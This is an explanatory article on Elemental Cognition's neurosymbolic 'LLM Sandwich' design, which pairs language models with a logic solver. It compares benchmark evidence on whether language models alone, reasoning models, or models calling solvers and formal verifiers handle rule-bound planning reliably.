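# Elemental Cognition in the debates over neurosymbolic AI and AI reliability

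## What did Elemental Cognition build, and why?

Elemental Cognition is a New York artificial intelligence company that the computer scientist David Ferrucci founded in 2015. It built software for decisions that have to obey strict rules, such as which flights a special fare allows, which courses a student still needs for a degree, and which employees can staff which projects. Large language models (LLMs), neural networks that answer by predicting text piece by piece, handled the conversation with the user. The decision was made by a reasoning engine, or solver, which is software that derives answers from written rules and facts by logical search. Ferrucci justified this division by arguing that nobody should rely on language models alone when the rules are strict and mistakes have serious consequences.

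### Watson and the idea behind the company

Ferrucci became known for leading the IBM team behind Watson, the question-answering system that beat champions Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter on the quiz show Jeopardy! in 2011. In Life Stories' *David Ferrucci Interview* (2024), he recalled that other IBM researchers had turned the project down as impossible before he took it on at the end of 2006. Existing systems answered about 35% of questions correctly on a much easier version of the task. Winning at Jeopardy! required 75% or better, plus a good estimate of one's own confidence, because players lose points for wrong answers. Watson could beat champions by 2011, though Ferrucci still put the chance of losing the televised game at 25 to 30%.

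He later criticised the hype around Watson, saying that people talked about it as something more than it was. In his view it was the most advanced open-domain question-answering system of its day, useful for search and for getting value out of large bodies of text. That ability is limited, because finding an answer in text is different from working one out. Erdem Özcan, a vice president at Elemental Cognition who had also worked on Watson, gave an example in the Earley AI Podcast's *The Future of Neurosymbolic AI with Erdem Özcan* (2024). A system that retrieves documents can quote the company's vacation policy, but to decide whether Andy may take next week off, it has to apply the policy to the days Andy has already used and the projects Andy has coming up.

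Ferrucci left IBM in 2012 for the investment firm Bridgewater Associates and founded Elemental Cognition in 2015, according to *Dave Ferrucci, Ph.D*, a biography from the Institute for Advanced Enterprise AI, the non-profit he went on to lead. His premise, as he told Life Stories, was that AI developers should "create intelligences that separate language, logic, and data". Language is for communicating with people. Logic is for exact inference, which general-purpose problem solvers already do well once someone has formalized the knowledge. Data records where each fact came from, so that a person can trace a conclusion to its source. Language models, he said, conflate the three. A model's grammar, its facts and any inference it performs all sit in the same learned weights, and no one can isolate and correct a single rule.

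Ferrucci gave this account in 2024, when language models were everywhere and he described his own vision as "right with a vengeance", so it probably includes some hindsight. The company's emphasis was different in its early work, when it described its scientific mission as building a machine that could read, understand and explain its answers. Its researchers proposed testing whether a system grasped where things are in a story, when events happen, how one event causes another and why the characters act as they do. A near-state-of-the-art system answered just 20% of their trial questions. The company kept its interest in explanation in the later product, but moved from understanding stories to solving problems with explicit rules.

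### Neural, symbolic and neurosymbolic

The product uses neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit symbols and rules, such as logic or programs. *Generative AI can't shake its reliability problem* (Meyer, 2024) traces the two halves to rival schools. In symbolic AI, dominant from the 1960s until the 1990s, people write the rules and the computer applies them. Neural networks infer patterns from many examples, and the resulting "rule" exists only as the behaviour of the whole network. According to *Why doesn't AI work very well*, from the British computing society BCS, symbolic systems were reliable and explainable but inflexible and laborious to program, while neural networks are flexible but unreliable and hard to inspect.

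The company focused on constraint problems, where symbolic methods have always been strongest. A constraint problem is a task whose answer must obey every stated rule and often must also be the best by some measure, such as the shortest route. A reasoning engine's specification is the set of written rules, facts and goals that it takes as given.

In a three-part series of essays, which the technology writer Irving Wladawsky-Berger summarised, Ferrucci explained why a specification should not be left in ordinary English for a language model to interpret. Natural language is efficient because it leaves so much to context, but this also means that two readers can understand the same sentence differently. Reliable decisions, in the words that Wladawsky-Berger (2024) quotes, "require precise semantics, or meaning". A programming language has precise semantics because a fixed procedure determines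 how to interpret each expression and how its meaning feeds into the next. However, most people who know a business's rules cannot program.

### The LLM Sandwich

Elemental Cognition built an architecture it called the LLM Sandwich, with language models on either side of a reasoning engine. The company's paper *Beyond LLMs* (Chu-Carroll, Beck and colleagues, 2024) describes the parts and compares the company's systems with OpenAI's GPT-4.

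An author who knows the rules of the application describes them in free English to a chat assistant. A language model then translates the description into Cogent, the company's restricted form of English, in which each sentence has only one meaning. Özcan's example on the podcast was a hospital rota. The author declares that nurses and shifts are types of thing, that a nurse may work on a shift, and that the system should assign nurses to shifts. The author then sets limits, such as that a nurse cannot work more than two shifts a day and that each department needs at least one nurse on every shift. The author can also attach penalties, so that leaving a department short counts as worse than refusing someone a day off. Because Cogent is readable as English, the author can check the translation against what they meant and correct it.

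A compiler then turns the Cogent text into logic. It doesn't use a language model, and the same text always gives the same logical form. The compiler checks for errors and inconsistencies, and it reports the inferences it had to make to complete the meaning of a sentence. An author can rule out an unwanted inference by declaring types and relationships explicitly.

The logic goes to the engine, which uses answer set programming (ASP), a logic programming method in which a programmer states rules and a solver finds the sets of facts that satisfy them. An ASP program typically defines the possible choices (any nurse could take any shift), forbids certain combinations, and ranks the rest. The company built its engine on Clasp, an existing solver whose search is "conflict-driven". When a series of choices leads to a contradiction, Clasp identifies which of them caused it, records that combination,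 and never tries it again. This can rule out huge numbers of candidates without checking each one. If a valid answer exists, the engine returns an optimal one. If not, it identifies the rules that prevent one or the information that is missing.

The platform also uses language models to communicate with users. They translate requests into calls to the engine, such as adding or removing a fact or asking for a new optimum, and turn the results back into conversation. The platform generates the interface for these calls from the specification, so developers can also connect buttons, maps or live data directly to the engine, without using the language model.

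In Elemental Cognition's *The LLM Sandwich*, Ferrucci said the crucial point was that the engine, not the LLM, solves the problem. This distinguishes the design from a chatbot with a calculator or search tool, though perhaps only by degree. Özcan himself described the engine as "a very capable tool". An ordinary chatbot may answer a question without using its tool, but in the Sandwich the decision always comes from the engine.

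The same essay is less clear about whether the engine is fixed. It first describes an engine that is not fine-tuned for particular problems, but later describes an architecture in which the engine, knowledge models and language models can all learn together through reinforcement learning. When the podcast's host assumed that the engine must use machine learning, Özcan said that it did not. He said it used operations research tools, the mathematical methods that airlines and factories have long used for planning.

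His answer also shows that Elemental Cognition's novelty was giving business analysts a way to use a powerful solver. Such solvers existed long before the company, and large firms such as airlines employ specialists to run them. Chu-Carroll and colleagues concede that building an application with the company's approach costs more than prompting a language model.

### An illustration with six cities

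The company's best-known application planned round-the-world trips for oneworld, an airline alliance that includes British Airways and Qantas. The following example is much simpler than the real product and uses approximate great-circle distances.

A traveller who lives in Sydney wants to visit Singapore, Tokyo, London, Madrid, New York and Los Angeles, then fly home. The fare allows the route to enter each continent only once. An author might type these requirements into the chat assistant and get back two sentences in the style of Cogent, one requiring the route to include each city exactly once and the other forbidding it to enter a continent more than once.

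After compilation, the problem has a precise form. Call the cities in order p₁ to p₆, and let p₀ and p₇ both be Sydney. The engine has to minimise the total distance

d(p₀, p₁) + d(p₁, p₂) + … + d(p₆, p₇)

under the condition that, for each of the three continents, there is at most one step at which the route arrives there from somewhere else.

Six cities can be visited in 6! = 720 orders. The rule requires the two cities on each continent to be visited consecutively, so there are 3! = 6 ways to order the continents and 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 ways to order the cities within them. That makes 6 × 8 = 48 valid orders, or one in fifteen.

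A solver does not need to list all 720. Suppose it tries Singapore first and London second. Tokyo is still unvisited, and reaching it later would mean entering Asia again, so all 24 ways of completing that route fail together. To find the shortest route, a solver can take any valid order, note its length, and add a new constraint: the next answer must be shorter. Say it begins with Tokyo, Singapore, London, Madrid, New York and Los Angeles, at 47,100 km. Swapping the two Asian cities gives 44,200 km. The solver then looks for a valid route below 44,200 km and establishes that there is none. That last failed search is the proof that the answer is optimal. (The same route flown backwards is equally long, so the traveller can pick a direction.)

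| Order of cities, from Sydney and back | Length | Valid under the example's rule? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Singapore, Tokyo, London, Madrid, New York, Los Angeles | 44,200 km | Yes, and the shortest |
| Tokyo, Singapore, London, Madrid, New York, Los Angeles | 47,100 km | Yes |
| Singapore, London, Madrid, New York, Los Angeles, Tokyo | 44,800 km | No, it enters Asia twice |
| New York, Los Angeles, Tokyo, Singapore, London, Madrid | 63,900 km | Yes |

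Now the traveller asks to start in Singapore and end in Tokyo. The language model converts this request into two facts, the first stop and the last stop, and passes them to the engine. No valid route satisfies both, so the engine returns the rule that blocks them, which allows only one entry per continent. The language model then turns this into a sentence explaining that the trip would enter Asia twice, so the traveller must give up one of the two requests. The rule is the only thing that excludes this route, which is only about 600 km longer than the best one and looks sensible on a map.

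The real oneworld Explorer fare is more complicated. It groups six continents into three zones and requires travel in one continuous direction between them, while generally allowing backtracking within a continent. Qantas' *oneworld Explorer Fare Quick Reference Guide* (2024) also limits a trip to one crossing each of the Atlantic and the Pacific, and caps the number of flights within each continent. The last route in the table would break these rules because it crosses the Pacific on the way to New York and again on the way to Tokyo. A ticket can include up to 16 flights, enough for 15 stops, and there are about 1.3 trillion ways to order 15 stops before choosing dates and flights.

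### The company's course

oneworld (2023) reported that by May 2023 it and Elemental Cognition had completed initial trials of the travel planner. That August, Elemental Cognition raised $59.95 million from 17 investors and was seeking another $5.75 million, according to a financial filing cited in ForkLog's *IBM veteran secures $60m for new AI startup*. In early 2024, Chu-Carroll and colleagues listed two deployed systems, the travel planner and a degree planner at a university they could not name, along with a prototype that assigned employees to projects.

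Ferrucci left within the year. On December 4, 2024, the Center for Global Enterprise (2024), a non-profit chaired by former IBM chairman Samuel Palmisano, announced the Institute for Advanced Enterprise AI, headed by Ferrucci. The institute is also a non-profit, and its stated purpose is to help business leaders use reliable AI that can explain its answers. The Center for Global Enterprise's *Institute for Advanced Enterprise AI* lists a team that includes Özcan as principal investigator and Adam Lally as senior researcher. The institute's platform joins language models to a "deterministic reasoning engine" and turns conversational English into structured code. This design is very similar to the LLM Sandwich, but neither the institute nor Elemental Cognition seems to have explained whether the institute uses the company's software.

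As of the end of 2026, it is unclear whether Elemental Cognition still operates. A correction of December 18, 2024 to Meyer's article confirms that Ferrucci had left, but the article still describes the company as an active business whose system powered oneworld's travel agent. The Institute for Advanced Enterprise AI describes the company's work in the past tense, which may mean only that Ferrucci is no longer involved. The company does not appear to have announced a closure, a sale or a new chief executive.

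## Were language models unable to reason reliably on their own?

The language models of 2024 were unreliable on the problems that Elemental Cognition chose. GPT-4 failed most of the company's planning tasks, and outside researchers later got similar results from models of that generation. The company attributed this weakness to how language models work and predicted that it would last. Since then, however, models that work through a problem before answering have become good at many such tasks without outside help, although they still make mistakes, particularly on large problems.

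### The argument for a fundamental limit

Chu-Carroll and colleagues accepted that language models would keep improving and that better prompts would help to some extent, but they still saw "fundamental limitations" in training a single statistical model on human language. An LLM does not translate its input into a formal representation, and it has no fixed procedure for answering a question. Engineers therefore cannot predict how rewording a prompt will change the output, and they must rely on trial and error when they ask for step-by-step reasoning or add examples. GPT-4 could also give different answers to the same question, even with its randomness setting at zero.

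Ferrucci was blunter in Elemental Cognition's summary of the results, writing that LLMs alone "do not, and will not, solve these problems reliably". In his view, reliable reasoning needs particular algorithms, such as backtracking (undoing a choice that leads to a dead end) and constraint propagation (using each choice to rule out others). He thought these would be "absurd to learn through natural language".

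This argument conflates capability with consistency. A system might be capable of solving hard scheduling problems and still get one in ten wrong, or solve a problem once and fail on the same problem later. Later progress has done much more to answer doubts about capability than doubts about consistency.

The opposing view is that scale and training would supply the reasoning. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) describes how, as computing power grew, methods that learned from large amounts of data tended to beat methods that experts designed using their knowledge of language. Models that had only learned to predict the next piece of text turned out to handle a vast range of tasks. Keller and Eisenmann also review evidence that networks develop internal circuits for multi-step symbolic reasoning without being designed to. If that is right, the idea that models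 could learn such algorithms from text is less absurd than Ferrucci supposed.

The computer scientist Richard Sutton calls this history the "bitter lesson". Scientific American quotes him as saying that adding a more hand-crafted symbolic element "is probably a mistake". In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, however, Vaishak Belle and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus reject the idea that "scaling is all you need" and point to persistent problems with symbolic reasoning in large models.

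### The comparison with GPT-4

The company tested its claim in three areas. For staffing, Chu-Carroll and colleagues drew random combinations from a set of 20 projects and 10 employees, which gave 87 solvable tasks. For travel, they shuffled the cities in 137 round-the-world itineraries from the oneworld planner's logs and asked for the best order, leaving out dates and flights. For degree planning, they removed the last one to five semesters from a valid transcript in each of eight majors and asked for a plan to fill the gap, which gave 40 tasks.

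They then asked GPT-4 to check its own invalid plans against the rules and repair them. The company's systems scored 100% on everything. GPT-4's results were as follows.

| GPT-4's result | Staffing | Travel | Degree planning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plans that obeyed every rule | 46% | 77% | 10% |
| Plans that were also optimal | 0% | 51% | 10% |
| Invalid plans in the second test | 47 | 20 | 36 |
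| Invalid plans it recognised | 2% | 75% | 42% |
| Repaired, of those it recognised | 0% | 47% | 7% |

GPT-4 produced no valid plans on the most complex fifth of the staffing and degree tasks. Travel was easier because a route that finishes one continent before starting the next usually satisfies the fare rules. When the researchers replaced the fare rules in the prompt with only an instruction to plan routes this way, GPT-4's share of valid routes rose from 77% to 84%. Applying many rules at once was therefore probably part of GPT-4's difficulty.

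The failures are too large to dismiss, but the experiment's design has several weaknesses. The researchers had built the winning systems, and they do not describe an independent judge. They put the rules in GPT-4's prompt but do not mention giving it a solver or a way to run code. The experiment therefore compared a language model alone with one attached to a solver, and did not test a model that writes its own program.

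The checking test is the weakest part. Every plan in it was invalid, so a program that always answered "invalid" would have scored 100%. The test also could not reveal whether a system wrongly rejects good plans. And because these were plans that GPT-4 had just got wrong, they were probably harder than average for it to judge. The repair percentages rest on tiny numbers: GPT-4 recognised about 1 invalid staffing plan, 15 travel plans and 15 degree plans. (The number of travel plans is also puzzling. If 23% of 137 routes were invalid, there should have been about 31 to repair, not 20.)

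Chu-Carroll and colleagues largely did not test consistency, which matters most to a business that wants reliable decisions. They listed giving the same answer twice as a requirement, but relied on informal observation and GPT-4's reputation for varying its answers. Their experiment is good evidence that GPT-4 could not do these tasks unaided, but weak evidence of what later models would do.

### What changed with reasoning models

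A reasoning model is a language model trained to work through intermediate steps before it answers. Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Blackboard Intelligence Can Surpass Autoregressive on Globally Constrained Problems*, tested several models on tasks very similar to the company's. These included nurse rostering, which the company used as an example, and job-shop scheduling, where each job has to pass through several machines in a set order and the aim is to finish all the jobs as early as possible.

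| How GPT-5.4 answered | Rosters that obeyed every rule | Optimal job-shop schedules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard mode | 15.8% | 11.0% |
| Standard mode, with a prompt to reason step by step | 51.0% | 30.0% |
| Thinking mode | 86.0% | 77.0% |

The prompt alone roughly tripled GPT-5.4's success, and the thinking mode improved it much further. These gains are hard to reconcile with the idea that such failures are built into language models. Performance still fell as problems grew. In thinking mode, GPT-5.4 found the optimal schedule every time for three jobs on three machines, 73% of the time for five on five, and never for eight on eight, where only 8% of its schedules came within 5% of the optimum. OpenAI has released stronger models since, so the problem size at which they fail has probably increased again.

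Jeon and colleagues attribute part of the problem to generating answers from left to right, which makes early choices hard to revise. They took a much smaller model that can fill in blanks in any order and added a procedure for searching and revising when the model's confidence was low. It solved 90.4% of a set of hard logic puzzles, against 73.2% for GPT-5.4 in thinking mode, though it had been trained on 30,000 similar puzzles. Revising earlier choices helped, as Ferrucci would have expected, but it did not require a logical reasoning engine.

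The clearest evidence of progress comes from planning, where a system has to find a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, wrote 360 new tasks, including stacking blocks, transporting goods and pushing boxes around a maze. They gave the models no tools and checked every plan with separate software. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 tasks, GPT-5 solved 205, GPT-4.1 solved 20 and GPT-3.5 solved none. The best of three conventional planners, with 30 minutes for each task, solved 234. GPT-4.1 is a successor to the model that Elemental Cognition tested, so its poor score supports the company's view at the time.

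The researchers also replaced every name in the tasks with a random string to test whether the models relied on familiar words. GPT-5's total dropped to 152 solved tasks, but Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231. Gemini often recognised the underlying puzzle in four of the eight task families. In the four it never recognised, it solved only a few tasks fewer than with the original names, so memory of similar puzzles does not explain most of its success.

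Corrêa and colleagues accepted any valid plan, but conventional planners keep a decisive advantage when the task is to find the shortest one. They also need far less computation, typically solving a task within seconds on one processor core. A conventional planner that cannot solve a task generally runs out of time or memory and returns nothing, whereas a language model can return a plan that looks complete but breaks a rule, which is why the researchers needed the separate checker.

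Other results depend heavily on the model. The system in *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) combines language models with a formal planning language. On PlanBench, an older and generally easier set of planning tests, Gemini-3-flash succeeded about 97% of the time with or without that system. GPT-5.4 did much worse alone, but with the system it scored 100% on three of the four test sets. *Can Large Language Models Reason and Optimize Under Constraints?* (2026) surveys the literature and concludes that models remain fragile when constraints interact strongly or the problem requires a deep search.

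### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

In June 2025, Apple researchers argued in *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025) that reasoning models fail once problems become complex enough. They tested models on puzzles of increasing size. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Solving it with n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves required.

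Models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 solved the small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to zero beyond a certain size. Near that size they also produced less reasoning, although they were well below their output limit. Giving them the solution method made no meaningful difference. Marcus used the results against LLMs in *A knockout blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM, and called the failure on the Tower of Hanoi puzzle "truly embarrassing".

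Lawsen (2025) argued in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that the experiment was faulty. Apple's researchers had included river-crossing puzzles that were impossible because the boat was too small, and had marked models down for not solving them. Long Hanoi solutions could also exceed the limit on a model's output, and some models stopped early to keep the answer short. When Lawsen asked for a program that prints the moves, several models solved the 15-disk puzzle, which takes 32,767 moves, in under 5,000 tokens (pieces of text). He ran too few trials to estimate success rates reliably.

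Apple's team then removed the impossible river crossings and the Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. They replied that the models had gone wrong long before running out of space. An eight-disk puzzle takes 255 moves to solve, and the models failed at around move 40. They also failed a river crossing that needs only 11 moves. Lawsen was right about the unsolvable puzzles, but stopping early cannot explain an illegal move at move 40. The models of early 2025 struggled to carry out long procedures exactly.

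The best models no longer fail just because a solution is long. Corrêa and colleagues used block-stacking tasks with up to 477 blocks, and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 34 of the 45. In another task family, GPT-5 produced a valid plan with 1,729 steps. These puzzles are different from Apple's, so the scores are not directly comparable.

Shojaee and colleagues ruled out code because they wanted to test the model's own reasoning, much as a teacher might ask students to work out an integral by hand. A business choosing software has no reason to impose that restriction.

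### Letting the model write the program

*CP-Agent* (Szeider, 2025) tested the option missing from Elemental Cognition's comparison by giving Claude Sonnet 4.5 a short prompt, a way to run Python and access to constraint solvers. The model read a problem in English, wrote the constraints as code, ran the solver and used the results to correct its work. It solved all 101 problems in a standard test set, including scheduling and routing problems, in each of three runs. Earlier researchers had reached about 70% with GPT-4-turbo, using a fixed sequence of steps.

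The perfect score is not directly comparable with that 70%, because Szeider first clarified 31 ambiguous problem statements in the test set and corrected 19 reference models used to check the answers. One routing problem did not specify whether to round or truncate distances, which can change the best route. So the perfect score depends partly on a person having stated the problems precisely.

Even so, Szeider's result weakens the case for building a special language around the solver. The agent resembles the LLM Sandwich, but it does not use Cogent or its compiler, and no human author checks the rules. The result still supports the company's view that a solver should do the search.

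*FrontierOR* (2026) tests models on a harder task, designing algorithms for large, realistic optimisation problems, and compares the results with solutions based on the commercial solver Gurobi. Current models still struggle to produce algorithms that are both correct and efficient. Among their most common errors is misstating the constraints, and a solver cannot correct that mistake.

### Solving a problem once and solving it every time

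By late 2026, the strongest evidence of AI's capability came from mathematics. Keller and Eisenmann note that language models reached gold-medal level at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students. *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (Li, Kargupta and colleagues, 2025) cites a research result, OpenAI's 2026 proof of blow-up in the Navier-Stokes equations of fluid flow. After these results, nobody can plausibly claim that AI built on language models is incapable of long, exact arguments.

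But researchers need only one correct proof. They can discard any number of failed attempts and confirm the one that works with a proof checker, which is software that verifies each step. A hospital, by contrast, needs a valid roster every week. If a model succeeds on 86% of rosters and its failures are independent, the chance of getting ten in a row right is 0.86¹⁰, or about 22%.

Small error rates also compound within a single answer. Lawsen discusses a simple model in which each token is correct with probability p and the system never corrects a mistake. An answer of T tokens is then fully correct with probability pᵀ, which is about 37% when p = 0.9999 and T = 10,000. He argues that this does not prove a fundamental limit, since models can adapt to their own limitations. A reasoning model can go back and fix a mistake, or write a short program in place of a long list of moves, but only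 if it detects that something is wrong.

Li and colleagues compared about 192,000 pieces of reasoning from 18 models with 1,346 recordings of people thinking aloud. People's reasoning tended to become incoherent when they got a problem wrong, but the models' incorrect reasoning stayed highly coherent, which makes their mistakes harder to spot by reading the explanation. The researchers also say that models still fail at simple tasks such as multiplication, but one of the main studies they cite for this is from 2023, so it is weak evidence about current models.

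Szeider's agent succeeded in all 303 attempts, which is much closer to the consistency a business would want. Even if the attempts were independent, a system with a true failure rate of about 1% could still produce a perfect record of that length. The same is true of the company's perfect score on 264 planning tasks. To promise a lower failure rate, a developer needs an argument about how the system works as well as a test score.

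### Does a model that calls a solver count as neurosymbolic?

Marcus thinks progress of this kind proves the advocates of neurosymbolic AI right. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, he discusses leaked source code from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The code included a 3,167-line component with 486 branch points, which he describes as classical symbolic AI. He writes that Claude Code "isn't better because of scaling". He also cites code interpreters, because a symbolic system does an important part of the work when a program runs.

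The leaked code is weak support for this. Nearly all software contains if-then rules, so their presence does not show that the rules, rather than the model, determine how to fix a bug. Solvers are a better example. In Szeider's experiment, the solver performed the search, and Szeider himself calls the approach neurosymbolic.

Others reply that the model deserves the credit, since it learned to write the code and decides how to use it. Szeider (2026), in the lecture slides *Neurosymbolic AI*, distinguishes agents from fixed workflows by whether the model decides when to call a tool. The instructions in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) partly support both sides. They tell the model to prefer running code to reasoning in words, and allow up to 20 runs per problem, but the model still has to decide what to write. Sutton's complaint was about hand-crafted additions, and may not apply to a general-purpose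 solver that a model chooses to use.

Marcus's account does not cover the planning results, because Corrêa and colleagues had switched tools off, and size alone does not explain them either. Corrêa and colleagues think GPT-5's large improvement over GPT-4.1 probably came from training specifically for problems that require reasoning. Elemental Cognition's researchers could point out that they had criticised models trained on human language, and that this newer training goes beyond it. But they had also said that overcoming the limits would take new architectures like their own, and reasoning models made most of their gains by training the existing architecture differently.

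## What does its guarantee of correct answers cover, compared with formal verification?

A perfect test score cannot rule out rare failures, so Elemental Cognition's claim to reliability rests mainly on how its engine works. Chu-Carroll and colleagues wrote that a system with an unambiguous specification is "guaranteed to produce correct, optimal answers even as task complexity increases". This is true if "correct" means correct according to the specification, but the answer may still be wrong for the person who asked.

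### What the engine guarantees

Call the written rules R, the stored facts F, and the user's requirements, as the engine receives them, U. Let c be the cost that the engine has to minimise, such as distance. The engine returns an answer x that satisfies R, F and U, with

c(x) ≤ c(y) for every other answer y that satisfies them.

If no such answer exists, the engine shows that there is none. As long as the solver has no bugs and enough time to finish its search, the result follows by logic, so there is no error rate to estimate.

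The guarantee does not cover whether R matches the real rules, whether F is true, or whether U is what the user meant. It also doesn't cover the choice of c. In the company's travel tests, the shortest route counted as the best, though a traveller might care more about price. In its degree planner, the plan that took the fewest semesters and left the most electives open counted as the best.

The company relied on language models to translate a user's request into formal requirements for the reasoning engine. Chu-Carroll and colleagues wrote that this step "works with high reliability for straightforward user requests", but did not measure its reliability separately. They also described their solutions as guaranteed to satisfy the user's requirements as far as the rules allow, but this guarantee covers only the requirements that reach the engine.

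### The six cities with a rule missing

Suppose the author of the six-city example forgets the sentence that forbids entering a continent more than once. The remaining sentences are clear and consistent, so the compiler reports no error. The engine still gives the right answer to the traveller's original request, because the valid 44,200 km route happens to be the shortest of all 720 orders. Someone who tested only that request would not notice the omission.

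Then the traveller asks to start in Singapore and end in Tokyo, which the full specification rules out. With the rule missing, there are 4! = 24 ways to order the other four cities. The engine picks Singapore, London, Madrid, New York, Los Angeles and Tokyo, at 44,800 km, and proves that none of the other 23 routes is shorter. The proof is sound, but the airline cannot sell this route at the special fare because it enters Asia twice.

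A false fact can have the same effect. If the rule is present but the data list Tokyo as being in North America, the engine accepts the same route.

Misunderstandings can also make the engine reject a trip that is possible. Say the traveller wants to start in Singapore and "finish Asia in Tokyo", meaning Tokyo should be the last Asian stop. If the language model records Tokyo as the last stop of the whole trip, the engine correctly reports that no valid route exists, even though the 44,200 km route is what the traveller wanted.

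### When a language model writes the rules

Cogent was meant to limit such errors by having a human author read the rules. The company's researchers also tested having a language model write the logic. *LLM-ARC* (Kalyanpur, Saravanakumar and colleagues, 2024) used FOLIO, a set of logic problems in fairly natural English. Each problem gives premises and a conclusion, and the system has to decide whether the conclusion is true, false or uncertain.

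In LLM-ARC, a language model called the actor translates the premises into an ASP program and writes tests for it. For the premise that all number plates in Istanbul begin with 34, one test adds an Istanbul plate that begins with something else, which should produce a contradiction. The ASP solver Clingo acts as the critic. It runs the program and the tests, then returns any errors with an explanation. The actor then revises its work, up to four times.

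| System | Accuracy on FOLIO |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-4 Turbo, answering directly | 67.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, reasoning step by step | 74.1% |
| GPT-4, trained on 1,001 FOLIO problems | 80.7% |
| LLM-ARC with 8 worked examples, no tests | 74.6% |
| LLM-ARC with 8 worked examples and tests | 81.2% |
| LLM-ARC with 20 worked examples and tests | 85.8% |
| LLM-ARC, trained on its own successful attempts | 88.32% |

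The tests clearly helped, and the best version beat the previous record of 78.9%, though that record was set on an older version of FOLIO. The test set was small. The LLM-ARC scores are consistent with 197 problems (the paper describes 203), so the lead over the best model without a solver was about 15 problems.

The best version still got about one problem in nine wrong, even though all its final programs ran. Kalyanpur and colleagues traced most of these errors to the translation into logic. ASP has no natural way to express that some unnamed person exists. The actor also had trouble with rules that relate two things of the same kind, and with words that named both a type and an individual, as in a problem stating that vacuums suck and that space is a vacuum.

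Passing tests does not guarantee that a program captures the intended meaning, because the same model writes both the program and the tests and can misread a premise the same way in both. The researchers acknowledged this limitation.

In *Instantiation-based Formalization of Logical Reasoning Tasks using Language Models and Logical Solvers*, Raza and Milic-Frayling make the general point that checking a translation from ordinary language "cannot provide formal correctness guarantees", because ordinary language is often ambiguous. Their system uses concrete examples to check each rule. On FOLIO, it could confirm only 25% of its answers, but all of those were right once the researchers corrected mistakes in the answer key.

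How much a solver helps depends on the language of the problem. In *FoVer*, Pei, Du and Jin had GPT-4o translate problems for a theorem prover. On ProofWriter, which consists of simple facts and rules, accuracy rose from 43.5% to 95.5%. On FOLIO, which uses more natural language, the prover did not help. GPT-4o scored 72.4% by reasoning in words and about 70% with the prover. Newer models translate better, but they cannot determine which meaning an author intended if the text allows two.

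### When a language model supplies the facts

Cora, the company's research assistant, took its facts from large collections of documents. *Multi-step Inference over Unstructured Data* (Kalyanpur, Saravanakumar and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an analyst who wants to know what will happen to bond yields in an emerging economy with falling growth and high inflation. Language models extracted statements about causes from the documents, and Cora joined the relevant ones into a map with a source for each link. The reasoning engine then worked out their combined effect. Users could delete a link or change its weight and run the analysis again.

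The researchers tested Cora on 25 questions from medical experts, alongside GPT-4 Turbo and two AI search tools, Perplexity and Elicit. They had no answer key, so experts spent up to five minutes checking each claim against its cited source.

| System | Citations that were not real scholarly sources | Claims that their source supported | Claims both supported and relevant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
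| GPT-4 Turbo | 42.9% | 25.0% | 23.9% |
| Perplexity | 0% | 21.1% | 10.0% |
| Elicit | 3.8% | 82.8% | 69.7% |
| Cora | 0% | 93.7% | 84.9% |

Cora did best, but its sources did not support about 8 of its 126 claims, and the engine would reason from such claims as if they were true. The evaluation did not test Cora without its reasoning engine, so its lead over Elicit may come from better extraction and citation. Kalyanpur and colleagues called the results preliminary. They measured whether claims matched their sources, which is a weaker test than checking whether Cora's overall conclusions about cause and effect were correct.

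### Checking answers against a written policy

Formal verification means proving by logic that a program, design or argument meets a specification. Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks (ARc) apply it to chatbots that answer questions about a company's policies. An, Bayless and colleagues describe the service in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*. Language models translate the policy document into logical rules, which experts at the company can then correct. When the chatbot answers a question, three language models separately translate the exchange into premises P and a conclusion C. ARc calls the answer valid only if the translations agree and a solver then finds that C follows from P and the policy rules.

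One of their examples shows why a solver is useful here. A senior with $35.40 wants to visit a park in the low season, and a chatbot wrongly replies that this is not enough. The ordinary senior price is $35.75, but visitors can also buy discounted credits. Using them reduces the senior discount but still lowers the total to $35.34. The solver found this exception, while two Claude models accepted the chatbot's answer.

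Amazon reports soundness above 99%. In logic, a sound checker never accepts anything invalid, but An and colleagues define soundness as the share of all decisions that are not wrongful approvals. A checker would therefore score 100% by approving nothing and 67% by approving everything in their test.

| Checker | Soundness, as Amazon defines it | Valid answers approved | Invalid answers approved |
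| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ARc, three translations must agree | 99.4% | 14.9% | 10 of 558 |
| ARc, one translation | 98.4% | 28.0% | 27 of 558 |
| Three language models acting as judges, all must agree | 98.2% | 32.4% | 30 of 558 |
| SelfCheckGPT, which compares repeated model answers | 93.0% | 86.3% | 118 of 558 |

ARc therefore withheld approval from about 85% of the valid answers. Of the 179 answers it approved, 10 were wrong, or about 1 in 18. Amazon's researchers argue that this trade-off suits regulated industries, because the chatbot can revise a rejected answer or pass the question to a person. That is reasonable if approving a wrong answer would do serious harm, but a company that sends most valid answers to its staff won't save much work.

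These results used policy rules that no human had corrected. In a separate case study, reviewers spent several hours correcting the rules for Ryanair's refund policy. ARc's approval of valid answers rose from 25% to 45.5%, and its wrongful approvals fell from two to none. The test had only 62 questions, and the reviewers had used about two thirds of them while correcting the rules. One error they found resembled the missing travel rule. The translation included a broad statement that passengers who don't fly get no refund, but missed a later exception for passengers whom the airline refused to let board.

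### Proof assistants and Fermat's Last Theorem

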